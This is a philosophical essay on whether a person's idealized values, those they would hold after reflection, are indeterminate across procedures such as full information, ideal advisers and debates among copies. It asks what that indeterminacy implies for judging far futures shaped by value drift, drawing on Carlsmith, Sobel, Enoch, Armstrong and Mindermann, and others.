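# Indeterminacy of idealized values and its consequences for judging far futures

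## Judging a far future by the values we would reach on reflection

A person's *idealized values* are the values they would hold if their knowledge, reasoning or character were improved in some way. Many philosophers think these values are a better guide to what is valuable for the person than what the person wants now. Writers on the long-term future also use them for the harder task of judging societies so remote that their members may care about nothing that people care about today. How well idealized values serve this purpose depends partly on whether a person has one set of them or many.

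In a hypothetical case, descendants of present-day humans live around thousands of stars a million years from now. For most of that time their ancestors competed for energy and territory, and the lineages that survived shared a passion for maintaining certain immense, slowly changing patterns in networks of machines. The descendants are intelligent and now peaceful, and they mourn when a pattern fails. They cannot explain to a human what is good about the patterns, because a human mind cannot hold the necessary concepts. Ines, who lives today, receives an accurate description of this future. Is it a good one?

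Ines could judge the future by her own present values. The patterns don't move her, and friendship, music and jokes seem to have gone, so she would call it a loss. Or she could judge it by the descendants' values, by which it is splendid. But nearly any future whose inhabitants won the contest that produced them is splendid by those inhabitants' values, so this test is not much use. She can still ask how she would regard the patterns if she understood them fully and had thought about them as long and as well as she liked.

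The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes a similar case in *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagines an enhanced version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him an ideal world in which light bounces among tiny mirror-like machines that compute something for which humans have no concept. The enhanced self says it is a little like happiness and probably not conscious. The alternative is a world of happy puppies, and the enhanced self insists that choosing it would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith does not know whether to believe him. Ines faces a similar difficulty, because the version of her who has finished reflecting may disagree with the descendants and may be no easier for her to understand than they are.

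### How values change without anyone choosing the change

*Value drift* is any change in the values that guide a civilization over generations. Argument, fashion, conquest and deliberate engineering can all cause it. So can selection, even if every individual keeps the same values for life. A *drifted future* is a far future run by descendants whose values differ greatly from present ones.

Selection requires only that agents differ in what they value, that their offspring or copies tend to share their values, and that some values lead their holders to gather resources faster. Suppose two groups begin with equal resources and, to use an illustrative rate, one gains 0.1% relative to the other every century. After a million years it holds about 22,000 times as much. Nobody in either group has changed their mind, and the slower group may have as many members as it started with, yet the civilization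 as a whole now pursues what the faster group wanted.

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how this could happen. He supposes that human minds come to run as software and can copy themselves. A copy that needs to do its accounts finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module than to keep its own. Later it also rents modules for language, and then for decisions about its private life. Copies that prefer to do these things themselves, as some people prefer to grow their own vegetables, lose out to those that rent. The result may be a rich, technically advanced economy of modules in which nobody is conscious. In a milder variant, the workers stay conscious but lose humour, art, love and play, because constant drudgery pays better. In both scenarios the loss comes from many small savings, without any agent deciding to abolish consciousness or fun.

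Bostrom argues that because evolution fitted human desires to older conditions, the fact that play was once adaptive is weak evidence that it will stay adaptive. If people wanted as many offspring as possible, for example, they would be eager to donate sperm and eggs, but most aren't. One hope is that play survives as a costly signal of quality, like the peacock's tail. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt: future minds may reproduce without sexual selection, auditors could inspect a mind's abilities directly, and much costly display, such as the ceremonial destruction of wealth, isn't worth having anyway. He does not predict any of these outcomes. He claims only that there is no strong reason to think future conditions will favor what people value, or to think that they won't.

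The economist Robin Hanson, in *On Evolved Values*, expects our descendants to value mainly reproduction. He sees no way to avoid this except by stopping evolution or slowing it drastically, which would take a strong government over the whole civilization. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* applies similar reasoning to space. Agents who value spreading for its own sake should outpace agents who worry about polluting the cosmos. The paper also concedes that almost any goal gives its holder some reason to gather resources, which limits the argument, because selection acts on values only where they affect expansion. Even there, selection need not favour anything as easy to recognize as a love of growth. The patterns in Ines's case might have spread because devotion to them held lineages together. The devotion would then be real, but the reason it spread would be unrelated to whether the patterns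 are worth having.

### Why people judge by idealized values

Bostrom asks whether people would, on reflection, favour a world of alien minds over one of human minds, and he thinks the answer depends largely on whether the alien minds are conscious. Before thinking very hard, people already have conflicting reactions to futures whose values have drifted from ours. *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future has recognisably human values, with the view that a great future must be radically different from humanity today. Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" is one version of the second view.

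The more general reason to judge by idealized values is that present values contain mistakes. Two of Carlsmith's short cases show different kinds. Alfred has a fact wrong. He wants his new puppy to be happy, but it is an unconscious robot, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Giovanni may have every fact right, but his beliefs are inconsistent. He believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two situations do not differ morally. If he had to drop one of these beliefs, it would be the last, so his idealized values include the first two.

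People also have attitudes they disown. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), a proposal about what an extremely capable AI should aim at, describes a man called Fred who decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's *extrapolated volition*, which is what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished to be. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so there is a plain sense in which he wants box B.

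An *idealization procedure* is a specified way of improving a person's knowledge, reasoning or character, such as supplying all the relevant information, allowing a thousand years of reflection, or holding a long debate among copies of the person. An *endpoint* is the set of values at which one run of such a procedure stops. *Idealizing subjectivism*, as Carlsmith defines it, is the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, the person would have certain attitudes toward it after idealization. The word "because" means that the wiser Ines's attitude is what makes the patterns valuable relative to Ines, if they are. Many people who are not subjectivists reject that claim but still think that a wiser Ines would be a good judge of the patterns.

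If attitudes create value, why improve them first? David Enoch pressed this question in a 2005 article, and Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out the challenge before answering it. Putting fresh batteries in a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a better watch tracks it more accurately. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and servicing the watch would be pointless. Enoch argues that subjectivists therefore have a natural reason to trust actual desires, but that doing so gives absurd results, as with Alfred. He argues that they get more plausible results from idealized desires only by quietly assuming that there was already a right answer to track.

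Sobel replies that a desire is a desire *for* some option, and a person with a false picture of the option isn't responding to that option. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the tester clears the person's palate, makes sure they are equally hungry each time and changes the order of the flavours. We can see why these steps help without knowing the favourite in advance.

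The reply seems right for Alfred and for Fred's boxes, but it helps less with Giovanni. Carlsmith points out that, of his eight cases, only Alfred's is simply a matter of getting what one already wants. In the others, reflection has to favour some of a person's attitudes over the rest. Giovanni could have accurate information about drowning children and suits and still not know which conviction should yield. Even the ice cream test may depend on an assumption that doesn't hold here. The tester varies the order because the last flavour can distort the taste of the next. It is much harder to say whether an effect of order on a person's values is also a distortion or simply one of the ways people come to have values.

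### Unknown, relative and indeterminate

Someone who doubts that idealized values can settle Ines's question might mean any of three things. The first is a doubt about knowledge. Perhaps there is a definite fact about what Ines would conclude, as there is about the trillionth digit of pi, but she has no way to work it out. Carlsmith describes people who see all uncertainty about values this way. On their view, each person is already running a process for figuring out their values, and nobody has finished the computation. If they are right, more thought or a trustworthy adviser would help.

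The doubt might instead be about differences between people. After reflection, Ines admires the patterns and her neighbour Tomas feels contempt for them. Idealizing subjectivism allows for this, and Carlsmith grants that it must also allow for some perfectly coherent agents who want to maximize suffering or eat bricks. Values are then *relative*, but the verdict is definite once we specify whose values we mean, since the future is good relative to Ines and bad relative to Tomas.

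Reflection can lead to different values even for one person. Suppose Ines would come to prize the patterns if she reflected in one way, but would think them an elaborate waste if she reflected in another way, just as carefully and with just as much information. If nothing about Ines or the world makes one of these the correct way for her to reflect, her idealized values are *indeterminate* on this point. Specifying whose values we mean doesn't settle the question, since both endpoints are hers. Even if a perfect predictor described both to her in full detail, she would still not know what to think of the patterns, because there is no fact about which endpoint is correct for her.

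Indeterminacy in this last sense is the subject here, and it is easily confused with the others. Yudkowsky groups some of them together. He uses "spread" for any case in which an extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, whether the cause is quantum randomness, an unknown but fixed fact, or a calculation nobody can carry out. This does little harm for his purpose, because an AI that cannot predict what people would want should hold back whatever the cause. The distinction matters a good deal for judging a far future, because if the calculation is merely too long, the future is still good or bad by Ines's idealized values. Yudkowsky also remarks that versions of Fred in different Everett branches (the parallel histories of one interpretation of quantum mechanics) would probably design different AIs. That is closer to indeterminacy, since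 each version grew out of the same man.

Agreement between people would not remove the problem either. If each person's reflection could end in admiration or contempt, depending on how it went, the verdict would still be unsettled. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that if there are no moral facts, there is little reason to expect different reflective procedures to end in the same place. Ethics, they say, has too many "free parameters". Even someone certain that only pleasure matters must still decide what sort of experience is best. They are asking whether societies will converge, but the same problem arises for one person who has not yet decided.

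### What divergence means to a moral realist

Moral realists interpret this divergence differently. According to Sayre-McCord's *Realism, Moral* (2013), they hold that people who make moral judgments are trying to report moral facts, and that such facts exist, so some of the judgments are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* adds that realists usually take the truth conditions of a moral sentence to be the same whoever utters it, which rules out the relativity that separated Ines from Tomas. For a realist, then, Ines's reflection works like the watch. If she concludes in one run that the patterns are precious and in another that they are worthless, she has made a mistake in at least one of them, and the divergence does not change the patterns' value.

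Perhaps nobody could spot the error. In a comment under his essay, Carlsmith separates realists who think that idealized attitudes always converge on the truth from those who think they may not. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends the second kind of realism, which it calls "divergentism". On this view, moral beliefs are true or false, and their truth is not relative to anyone, yet people who have no cognitive shortcomings, and know this about each other, could still disagree. Even flawless reasoners could therefore be wrong about the patterns. Realism also leaves open that the moral facts might not rank every pair of futures, though that would be a gap in the facts, not a result of how Ines happened to reflect.

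The three positions imply much the same conduct in practice. If reflection converges on an independent truth, Ines should reflect. If it does not reliably converge, reflecting is still her best attempt, and if her idealized attitudes create the value, reflecting is how she finds out what it is. Carlsmith once took this as a reason to treat idealizing subjectivism as a working assumption whether or not realism is true. He later lost confidence in it, partly because he came to doubt that "do your idealization procedure" refers to one well-defined thing. The worry about indeterminacy starts from his argument that neither the world nor a person's own attitudes determine which procedure is privileged.

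Anyone who thinks that idealized attitudes create value, or gives the view some credence, faces two questions. Would different careful ways of reflecting lead one person to widely different values or to similar ones? And which verdicts on far futures hold despite this indeterminacy? Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so some verdicts may hold on every acceptable way of reflecting, a test philosophers call supervaluation. A future devoted to eating bricks probably fails that test. It is much less clear whether the test gives any verdict on Ines's descendants.

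## Arguments that no single way of idealizing is correct

Philosophers described procedures for idealizing a person's values long before anyone used them to judge the far future. These procedures would change a person in different ways, and if one were correct, the others would be mistaken.

### Five procedures and one attachment

Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) treats moral claims as claims about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. The observer is also consistent, dispassionate and "disinterested", meaning without special concern for any particular person or thing, but is otherwise a normal human being.

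In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt started from the person's own desires. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for exposing it to logic and the relevant facts repeatedly, vividly and at suitable moments.

In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton imagines a version of a person who has full and vivid information and makes no errors of reasoning. On Railton's account, the actual person's good is what this informed version, considering the actual person's situation and ignorance, would want the actual person to want.

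David Lewis argues in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) that valuing something means desiring to desire it, and that a value is whatever we would value if we imagined it as fully as possible. Sobel points out that Lewis requires accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition (2004) adds faster thinking and a change of character towards the person we wish to be.

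Suppose Ines grew up speaking a small mountain language and wants people to still speak it in ten thousand years, even if that makes the future somewhat poorer. She also finds this wish parochial and would rather not have it.

Firth's observer has no special concern for any particular language, so Ines's wish for the language to survive disappears. Brandt's treatment would probably leave the wish intact, because she got it from songs and grandparents and it doesn't depend on a false belief. On Railton's account, the informed Ines might no longer care about the language herself but still want the actual Ines, who needs roots, to go on loving it. On Lewis's account, the language's survival is not one of her values if she still wants to be rid of the desire after fully imagining both outcomes. Extrapolated volition probably drops the wish too, unless knowing more would change her mind about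 what sort of person to be.

Some of this disagreement arises because the three had different subjects. Firth was analysing moral judgment, Railton was analysing a person's own good, and Yudkowsky was proposing a target for an AI. But each account can be used to answer the question of what Ines would value after some improvement, and the answers conflict even though no one has misdescribed her.

### Choosing a procedure without consulting Ines

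In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith asks what could select one idealization procedure. He considers something independent of the person's attitudes, the person's current attitudes, and the attitudes the person would have after idealization, and he finds serious problems with each.

Carlsmith begins with an easier case, a robot called Clippy whose program contains a line telling it to maximize paperclips. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the line stayed the same. But they would not need to, because they could learn what Clippy values by reading the line. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such line, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and wishes. If so, the idealizing procedure has to produce their settled values, and there is no fixed text for checking whether it preserved the old values or replaced them.

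Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that ignores attitudes. Once Ines knows every fact, she has nothing left to learn about the world, and whatever remains is up to her. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view but also several doubts. Some people don't want the whole truth, and it isn't obvious why their idealized selves must have it. Full information would also change a person enormously. If someone turned an ant into a godlike being with full information, few people would think that the being's preferences settled what was valuable for the ant, and it's hard to say why humans should be different.

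The deeper problem is that information may be unable to settle what someone should value. Many people who deny independent moral facts agree with Hume that no fact about the world determines what you should want for its own sake. If that is right, knowing all the facts wouldn't settle it either, so a fully informed Ines could still love her language and wish she didn't.

So the procedure needs more than information, and each addition involves a value judgment. In one of Carlsmith's cases, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity instead if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Denny could also vividly imagine thirty years of playing the piano, so someone has to decide which things he pictures and for how long. Carlsmith raises similar questions about the rule that people should reflect calmly, and about "reflective equilibrium",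 the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit, which requires deciding how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Nick Beckstead suggested to him that we could use whatever balance works in physics or mathematics, where we can check the answers. Carlsmith replies that we favor simplicity in physics because simple theories tend to be true, and he says this reason doesn't apply where there is no independent truth.

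This problem arises when copies of a person debate one another, and simple arithmetic can show it. Suppose nine copies of Ines rank three futures after a long discussion.

| Copies | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. If the copies eliminate the future with the fewest first choices and vote again, C beats A by five to four. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, B wins with 11 points against 8 each for A and C. One could argue for B because a majority prefers it to each of the others when they are compared in pairs. That standard is reasonable, but it rests on a view about how to treat disagreement fairly, which the copies' rankings do not contain.

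A procedure also has to exclude brainwashing, and Carlsmith doubts that anything independent of the person's attitudes determines what counts as brainwashing. He imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too may regard it as brainwashing before he reads it, but would regard it as an insight afterwards. Carl Shulman suggested that a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its message was. The novel would pass that test, because it works through its content. But the test would count against Ines's love of her language, since she would love a different one if she had been born in another valley.

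### Letting Ines's attitudes decide

Treating whichever procedure Ines favours as the right one would fit the spirit of subjectivism, but she may not favour any one procedure. On some days she trusts detached argument, and on others what she feels when she goes home. Carlsmith compares the proposal to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting rule to choose one by voting under the best rule.

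Even if she had a clear preference, it isn't obvious why it should outrank her other attitudes. In another of Carlsmith's cases, Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Idealizers usually keep the wish and remove the desire. Most of us are glad of that result, but the wish and the desire are both just attitudes of Harriet's, and it's not clear that the wish has more authority just because it is about another desire. Carlsmith thinks there may be a case for favouring coherence in such conflicts, but he doesn't make it.

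Another difficulty is that Ines could never be wrong about how to reflect. If her present preference fixes the procedure and the procedure fixes her values, no result could count against the preference. But someone who discovers that a favourite method of reflection would lead them to abandon something they cherish may well conclude that the method is at fault. Some people would also choose badly by almost anyone's standards, for example by fixing their present beliefs permanently or happily staring at a hypnotic pattern that rewrites their minds. The natural response is that they wouldn't choose this if they were better informed, but that already appeals to their idealized attitudes.

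That appeal is circular if it means only that the right idealization is the one an idealized person would choose. It might help to require that the person who comes out of a procedure endorse having gone through it. Carlsmith objects that this requirement is too easy to meet. Suppose a procedure leaves Ines caring above all about paperclips. She will endorse it, whether it was decades of study or a week of brainwashing, because the world now has one more person working for paperclips. The requirement does exclude a few cases. For example, brainwashing that left Ines caring mostly about freedom from manipulation might lead her to condemn it. But the requirement still allows a very wide range of procedures, most of which have little to do with anything she cares about now.

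Mixing present and idealized attitudes leads to a regress. Suppose that what is valuable for Ines is what ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years. A hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten would miss, and a billion years of thinking might reveal more than a thousand would. In practice one stops somewhere, but here the result of the process is supposed to be what makes something valuable, so any stopping point needs a justification, and a more thorough process always seems possible.

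A more modest proposal, made in a comment under the essay, is that Ines could trust a slightly improved version of herself to choose the next small improvement, and so on, with each version approving the next. This would prevent the sudden conversion to paperclips, because the actual Ines would reject the first step. Carlsmith accepts it as a sensible way to decide whom to trust. But the commenter admits that it quickly becomes less useful once the most obvious faults are gone, and that even early steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Ines might approve every step in each of several chains that end in very different values.

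### Whether there is any reason to idealize

A good reason for idealizing would both defend the practice and help us select a procedure, since we could keep the steps that serve the reason and discard the others. In *Why idealize?* (2005), Enoch used the example of the watch to argue that subjectivists have no such reason.

Sobel reviews the reasons for idealizing that Enoch considers. One is that idealized desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch answers that someone could construct any number of theories to fit the results, so a theory needs some other attraction. Another reason, which Lewis had suggested, is that people already idealize when they try to imagine an option more fully before trusting their desire for it. Enoch thinks they do this because they implicitly believe in facts about value that a fuller imagination would help them detect. He concedes that his argument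 doesn't apply to philosophers who appeal to these practices while openly proposing to replace the ordinary idea of value because nothing real matches it. Sobel observes that many prominent idealizers, including Lewis, Brandt and Railton, offered their theories in that spirit.

Sobel's own reason for idealizing is the one behind the ice cream test. He borrows the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's idea of a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what an option would be like. He also rejects the assumption that subjectivists should start from actual desires, since these include some that the person disowns. A visitor who asks local people where to eat relies on better-informed tastes without feeling that anyone has imposed alien values on him.

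This gives subjectivists a reason to inform a person before listening to their desires, and it also rules out some procedures. But it does little to answer Ines's question. For one thing, the forecast may be impossible even for an ordinary life. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody can know first-hand what each of their possible first kisses would be like, because after trying some of them they would no longer be a person who has never kissed anyone. He still regards this as a serious problem for full-information theories.

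A second limit, which matters more for far futures, is that Sobel is defending a theory of well-being, in which the options are ways the person's own life might go. Ines will be dead long before her descendants tend their patterns. An accurate forecast of what tending them is like from the inside would require concepts her mind cannot hold, so she would have to become a different kind of creature to understand it. A forecast of what it looks like from outside would leave out whatever the descendants find precious. Aiming for accuracy doesn't settle which forecast she should have, or how much she may change to get it.

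Enoch rejected the reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But even if Sobel is right, Ines's conflict about her language remains, like Giovanni's about the suit, because it doesn't rest on a misunderstanding.

### Goals and mistakes that produce the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its mistakes. So even if idealizing Ines's values means pursuing her goals without her mistakes, studying her choices closely is not enough to tell us how to do it.

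A policy π describes a person by giving the action they would take in every possible situation. A *reward function* R represents the person's goals by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* p represents the person's reasoning, including every bias and lapse, and turns a reward function into a policy. The pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p such that p(R) = π. This is true because one possible planner outputs π for every reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no goals. More observation won't help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows the whole policy.

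When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann consider pairs made up of a person's goals and the way the person turns goals into behavior, and they measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They show that certain absurd pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits the person's behavior, π. In one, the person has no goals and just happens to be built to follow π. In another, the person's only goal is to do whatever π prescribes. Both are nearly as simple because a program that outputs the simplest fitting pair needs only a short addition to compute π from that pair and build the absurd pair from π.

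They also take a sensible pair (p, R), reverse the sign of every reward, and replace the planner with one that reverses whatever goals it receives before acting on them. The new planner −p satisfies −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the new pair's description is almost no longer than the original's. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell an Ines who loves her language and acts on this fairly sensibly from an Ines who hates it and always acts on the opposite of what she wants.

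These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, and that people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. This support is fairly weak, because an explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest one available, particularly if Ines's goals and habits generated her behaviour. The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture.

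It matters for the philosophical argument that the policy covers *every* situation, including what Ines would say and do after a thousand years of study, after a debate among copies, or after reading the novel that makes people egoists. Armstrong and Mindermann apply their model to a similar case, in which someone manipulates a person into new behaviour. On one reading, the person reasons perfectly throughout and has goals that depend on whether the manipulation has occurred. On another, the goals never change, and the manipulation stops the person from pursuing them. Both readings predict every action correctly. So a complete list of what Ines's possible selves would do doesn't show which of them learned something and which the novel corrupted.

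*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, notes that no data will ever change the relative probability of two physical theories that make identical predictions, and that either can be used to make predictions, so it matters little which one we choose. But someone who wants to give Ines what she values needs to know whether she has a given set of goals or their exact opposite.

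The theorem is still weaker than it may look, because it concerns only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house and calls. She may want Bob's money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the only hand that beats hers. Her goals in the two cases are opposite, but her action is the same. If we could read the procedure in her head, and knew what its parts represent, we could see whether she was judging from the cards or from Bob's manner. Working out what the parts represent is hard for a program and much harder for a brain, but the brain may well contain the facts that settle which goals a person has. If so, Ines's goals are determinate, even though someone who observes only her behaviour can't know them. To conclude from the theorem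 that her goals are indeterminate, one must also hold that having goals consists entirely in actual and hypothetical behaviour.

People do judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Ines could use them to interpret herself, but she would then be relying on some of her present attitudes to judge the rest, which raises the difficulties Carlsmith describes.

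### Convergence, commitment and vagueness

The most hopeful reply is that the choice of procedure makes no difference in the end. With enough time and checking, Ines's conclusions might stop changing. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but Ines might settle on one set of values after a million years of solitary study and on another after a million years of debate among copies of herself. The reply works only if a wide variety of procedures settle on roughly the same values, and nobody has an argument that they must. A subjectivist who follows Hume has some reason to doubt that they would, since on that view a fully informed mind could value almost anything.

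Another reply is that Ines is already working out her values in her own way, and idealization only continues this. The reply is convincing for some people. A scholar who has tested her convictions by the same method for forty years, and would defend it against the alternatives, may have a commitment definite enough to extend. Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a commitment. There is a fact about what kind of debate a man would set up in any given situation, but it might depend on the weather or what he had for breakfast. Calling some of these choices his plan and the others noise divides his behaviour into goals and errors, and by the theorem the choices alone don't determine that division. Something else may determine it, perhaps the structure of his thinking, but nobody has yet identified what.

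The reply that concedes most, and is hardest to dismiss, is that "what Ines would value on reflection" may be vague in the same harmless way as "bald". Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet plenty of men are bald. Alfred and his robot puppy are a clear case, because any procedure that told him the truth would give the same result. Carlsmith thinks that demands for an exact definition are easy to make and often unproductive, and that it may be right to tolerate even a great deal of indeterminacy. Whether tolerance is enough for Ines depends on how many of her questions about the future have a clear answer, as Alfred's does, and how many do not, like the question of what should happen to her language.

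Arguments about which procedure is correct cannot supply that proportion. No voting rule is uniquely correct for the nine copies, and with the rankings in the table, the choice of rule changes the winner. If all nine had put B first, B would have won under all of those rules, and the lack of a correct rule would not have mattered. Carlsmith's objections apply equally in both cases, because they concern the rule and not the rankings. They make it possible that two careful idealizations of Ines would disagree with no fact to decide between them. How often this would happen, and over what, depends on how a person's values respond to information, argument and experience.

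## Thought experiments on the order in which a person learns and reflects

Suppose everyone agreed to idealize people by giving them full information, so that Ines's idealized values are the ones she would hold if she knew everything relevant. This settles what she knows at the end, but not which facts she learns first, what form they take, or whether she reads about a way of life or lives it. If such details change the values she ends up with, even one agreed procedure has several possible endpoints. Her values would then show *path dependence*, meaning that the endpoint depends on the order in which the same information, arguments or experiences arrive.

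Philosophers have examined this possibility mostly through thought experiments in which an all-knowing adviser tells an ordinary person what is good for her. Ines's question is harder because she wants her adviser to judge the lives of strangers a million years away. But any trouble the adviser has in judging ordinary lives will also arise in judging theirs.

### Living every life before judging any

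Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers came to require that an adviser live the lives she judges. Someone who knows about only one option can't say whether another is better, so the adviser must know about all of them and understand what she knows. To choose between two films, she also needs to know what effect each would have on her, and only someone who watches them knows that. If the same is true of lives, she must have experienced every life open to the person she advises.

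Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that such accounts are unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on what his objections mean for Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, identifies two claims behind his argument: that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

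Suppose first that the adviser remembers everything. She spends one life as a surgeon and the next as a shepherd in Ines's valley. A shepherd who remembers forty years of operating theatres will find the evenings quiet in a way that no ordinary shepherd does. She learns what a shepherd's life is like for a former surgeon, which isn't what Ines wanted to know. If she lives the lives in the opposite order, her memories of herding change how she experiences the surgeon's life instead. Ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 orders, and full information gives no reason to prefer any of them.

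Sobel thinks the adviser would do better to forget each life before living the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Forgetting keeps earlier lives from affecting how she experiences later ones, much as a tester clears a person's palate between ice creams. But once the memories return, her outlook reflects all ten lives at once and is no longer the surgeon's or the shepherd's. Sobel argues that suddenly recalling a life from such a different outlook may be so unlike living it that she can't judge it properly. If the memories never returned, nobody could compare the lives, because there would be ten people who each knew only one.

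He also worries that the process would drive her mad. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because anyone who could go through all this and stay sane might be too unlike Ines to speak for her. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations full information removes help to shape our capacity to value things as we do, which explains why the problem is so hard to solve. Even a sane adviser's outlook would keep changing, so her advice on one day might contradict her advice on another, and treating one day's advice as authoritative seems arbitrary.

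### Whether the adviser has to live the lives at all

The weakest point in Sobel's argument is probably the claim that some lives can be judged only from the inside. A comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, evidently by Yudkowsky, disputes it with the example of heroin. An addicted version of him would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that predictable enthusiasm to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather judge possible experiences by his present values, with accurate knowledge of what those experiences would be like.

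This reply removes the need to live lives in some order. It also explains why having lived a life doesn't automatically make someone the best judge of it. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a case in which experience distorts judgment in the other direction. You know that if you marry, you will wish you were single, and if you stay single, you will wish you were married, so either way you would recommend the life you didn't live.

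But the reply depends on present values that are definite enough to judge with. Yudkowsky's present values give a clear answer about heroin, but Ines's give no clear answer about her language, because she wants it to survive and also wishes she didn't want that. The comment concedes that its proposal moves Sobel's problem elsewhere more than it solves it, since someone still has to say how a person's care for her future selves should weigh desires she doesn't yet have.

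Another of Sobel's objections is weaker. An adviser used to a vastly richer existence might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. The same comment attributes this conclusion to the adviser's comparison of the two lives. People feel a loss roughly two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, so an adviser who saw the ordinary life as a fall from her own would judge it too harshly. She would avoid this bias if she considered how the ordinary person would experience improvements. Another commenter observes that the natural advice would be to raise the person to the adviser's level.

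The essay's main proposal, following an idea of Bostrom's, is to replace the single adviser with a parliament. Its members are many versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. Each has to live only one life, so none needs amnesia. But no member can compare her own life with all the others, and if most possible lives drive a person mad, a random selection would produce a mostly mad parliament. One commenter adds that each member might vote for whatever would make the person more like herself. The essay offers the parliament as a way for an AI to estimate what someone values, and concedes that it may not work as a definition of value. The proposal in effect accepts that full information does not have one endpoint, and offers a way to deal with many.

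### The same facts in different forms

An adviser who only learned facts about different lives, without living them, would still face a problem about how those facts are presented. In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) raises this problem for Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, in which, as Velleman describes it, the patient draws on the science of the day and other publicly available evidence. Velleman objects that someone can represent the same fact in different ways, and that the choice of representation can affect what the patient comes to want.

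For example, suppose the last native speaker of Ines's language will die three hundred years from now. She could learn this from a line in a table of extinct languages, or from a recording in which an old man tells jokes to an empty kitchen because nobody else would understand them. Both are accurate. Brandt asks for vividness, which seems to favour the recording, but an equally vivid film could show the clinic that the money spent on saving the language would have paid for. Brandt also requires that any change in desire come from the content of the information, which excludes a desire caused by a pleasant narrator. But Ines can't take in the content without some words, sounds or pictures, and there is no neutral version to compare the others with.

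Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, raises a related difficulty about which facts to include. If we include only the science of the person's own day, her good depends implausibly on when she was born. Without that limit, she may need many lifetimes to learn enough.

One answer to Velleman is to give Ines every fact in every form, which would prevent anyone from influencing her by leaving things out. But hearing the old man's jokes after a week of films about clinics is a different experience from hearing them first, so the question of order remains. The answer works if the effects of presentation wear off as Ines sees more versions, but not if early impressions affect how she interprets later ones.

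### An adviser who could be anyone

Rosati (1995) thinks the problem is the idea of the adviser herself. People want to evaluate their options from outside the lives those options would give them, which she calls a bird's-eye point of view. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains her argument with two choices. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy to idealize, because eating one flavour doesn't change the taste with which you would judge the other. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because it is partly a choice about which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normally a person can fully appreciate only the life that fits her own sensibilities. Rosati argues that someone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so much of a chameleon that she had no personality of her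 own with which to prefer either.

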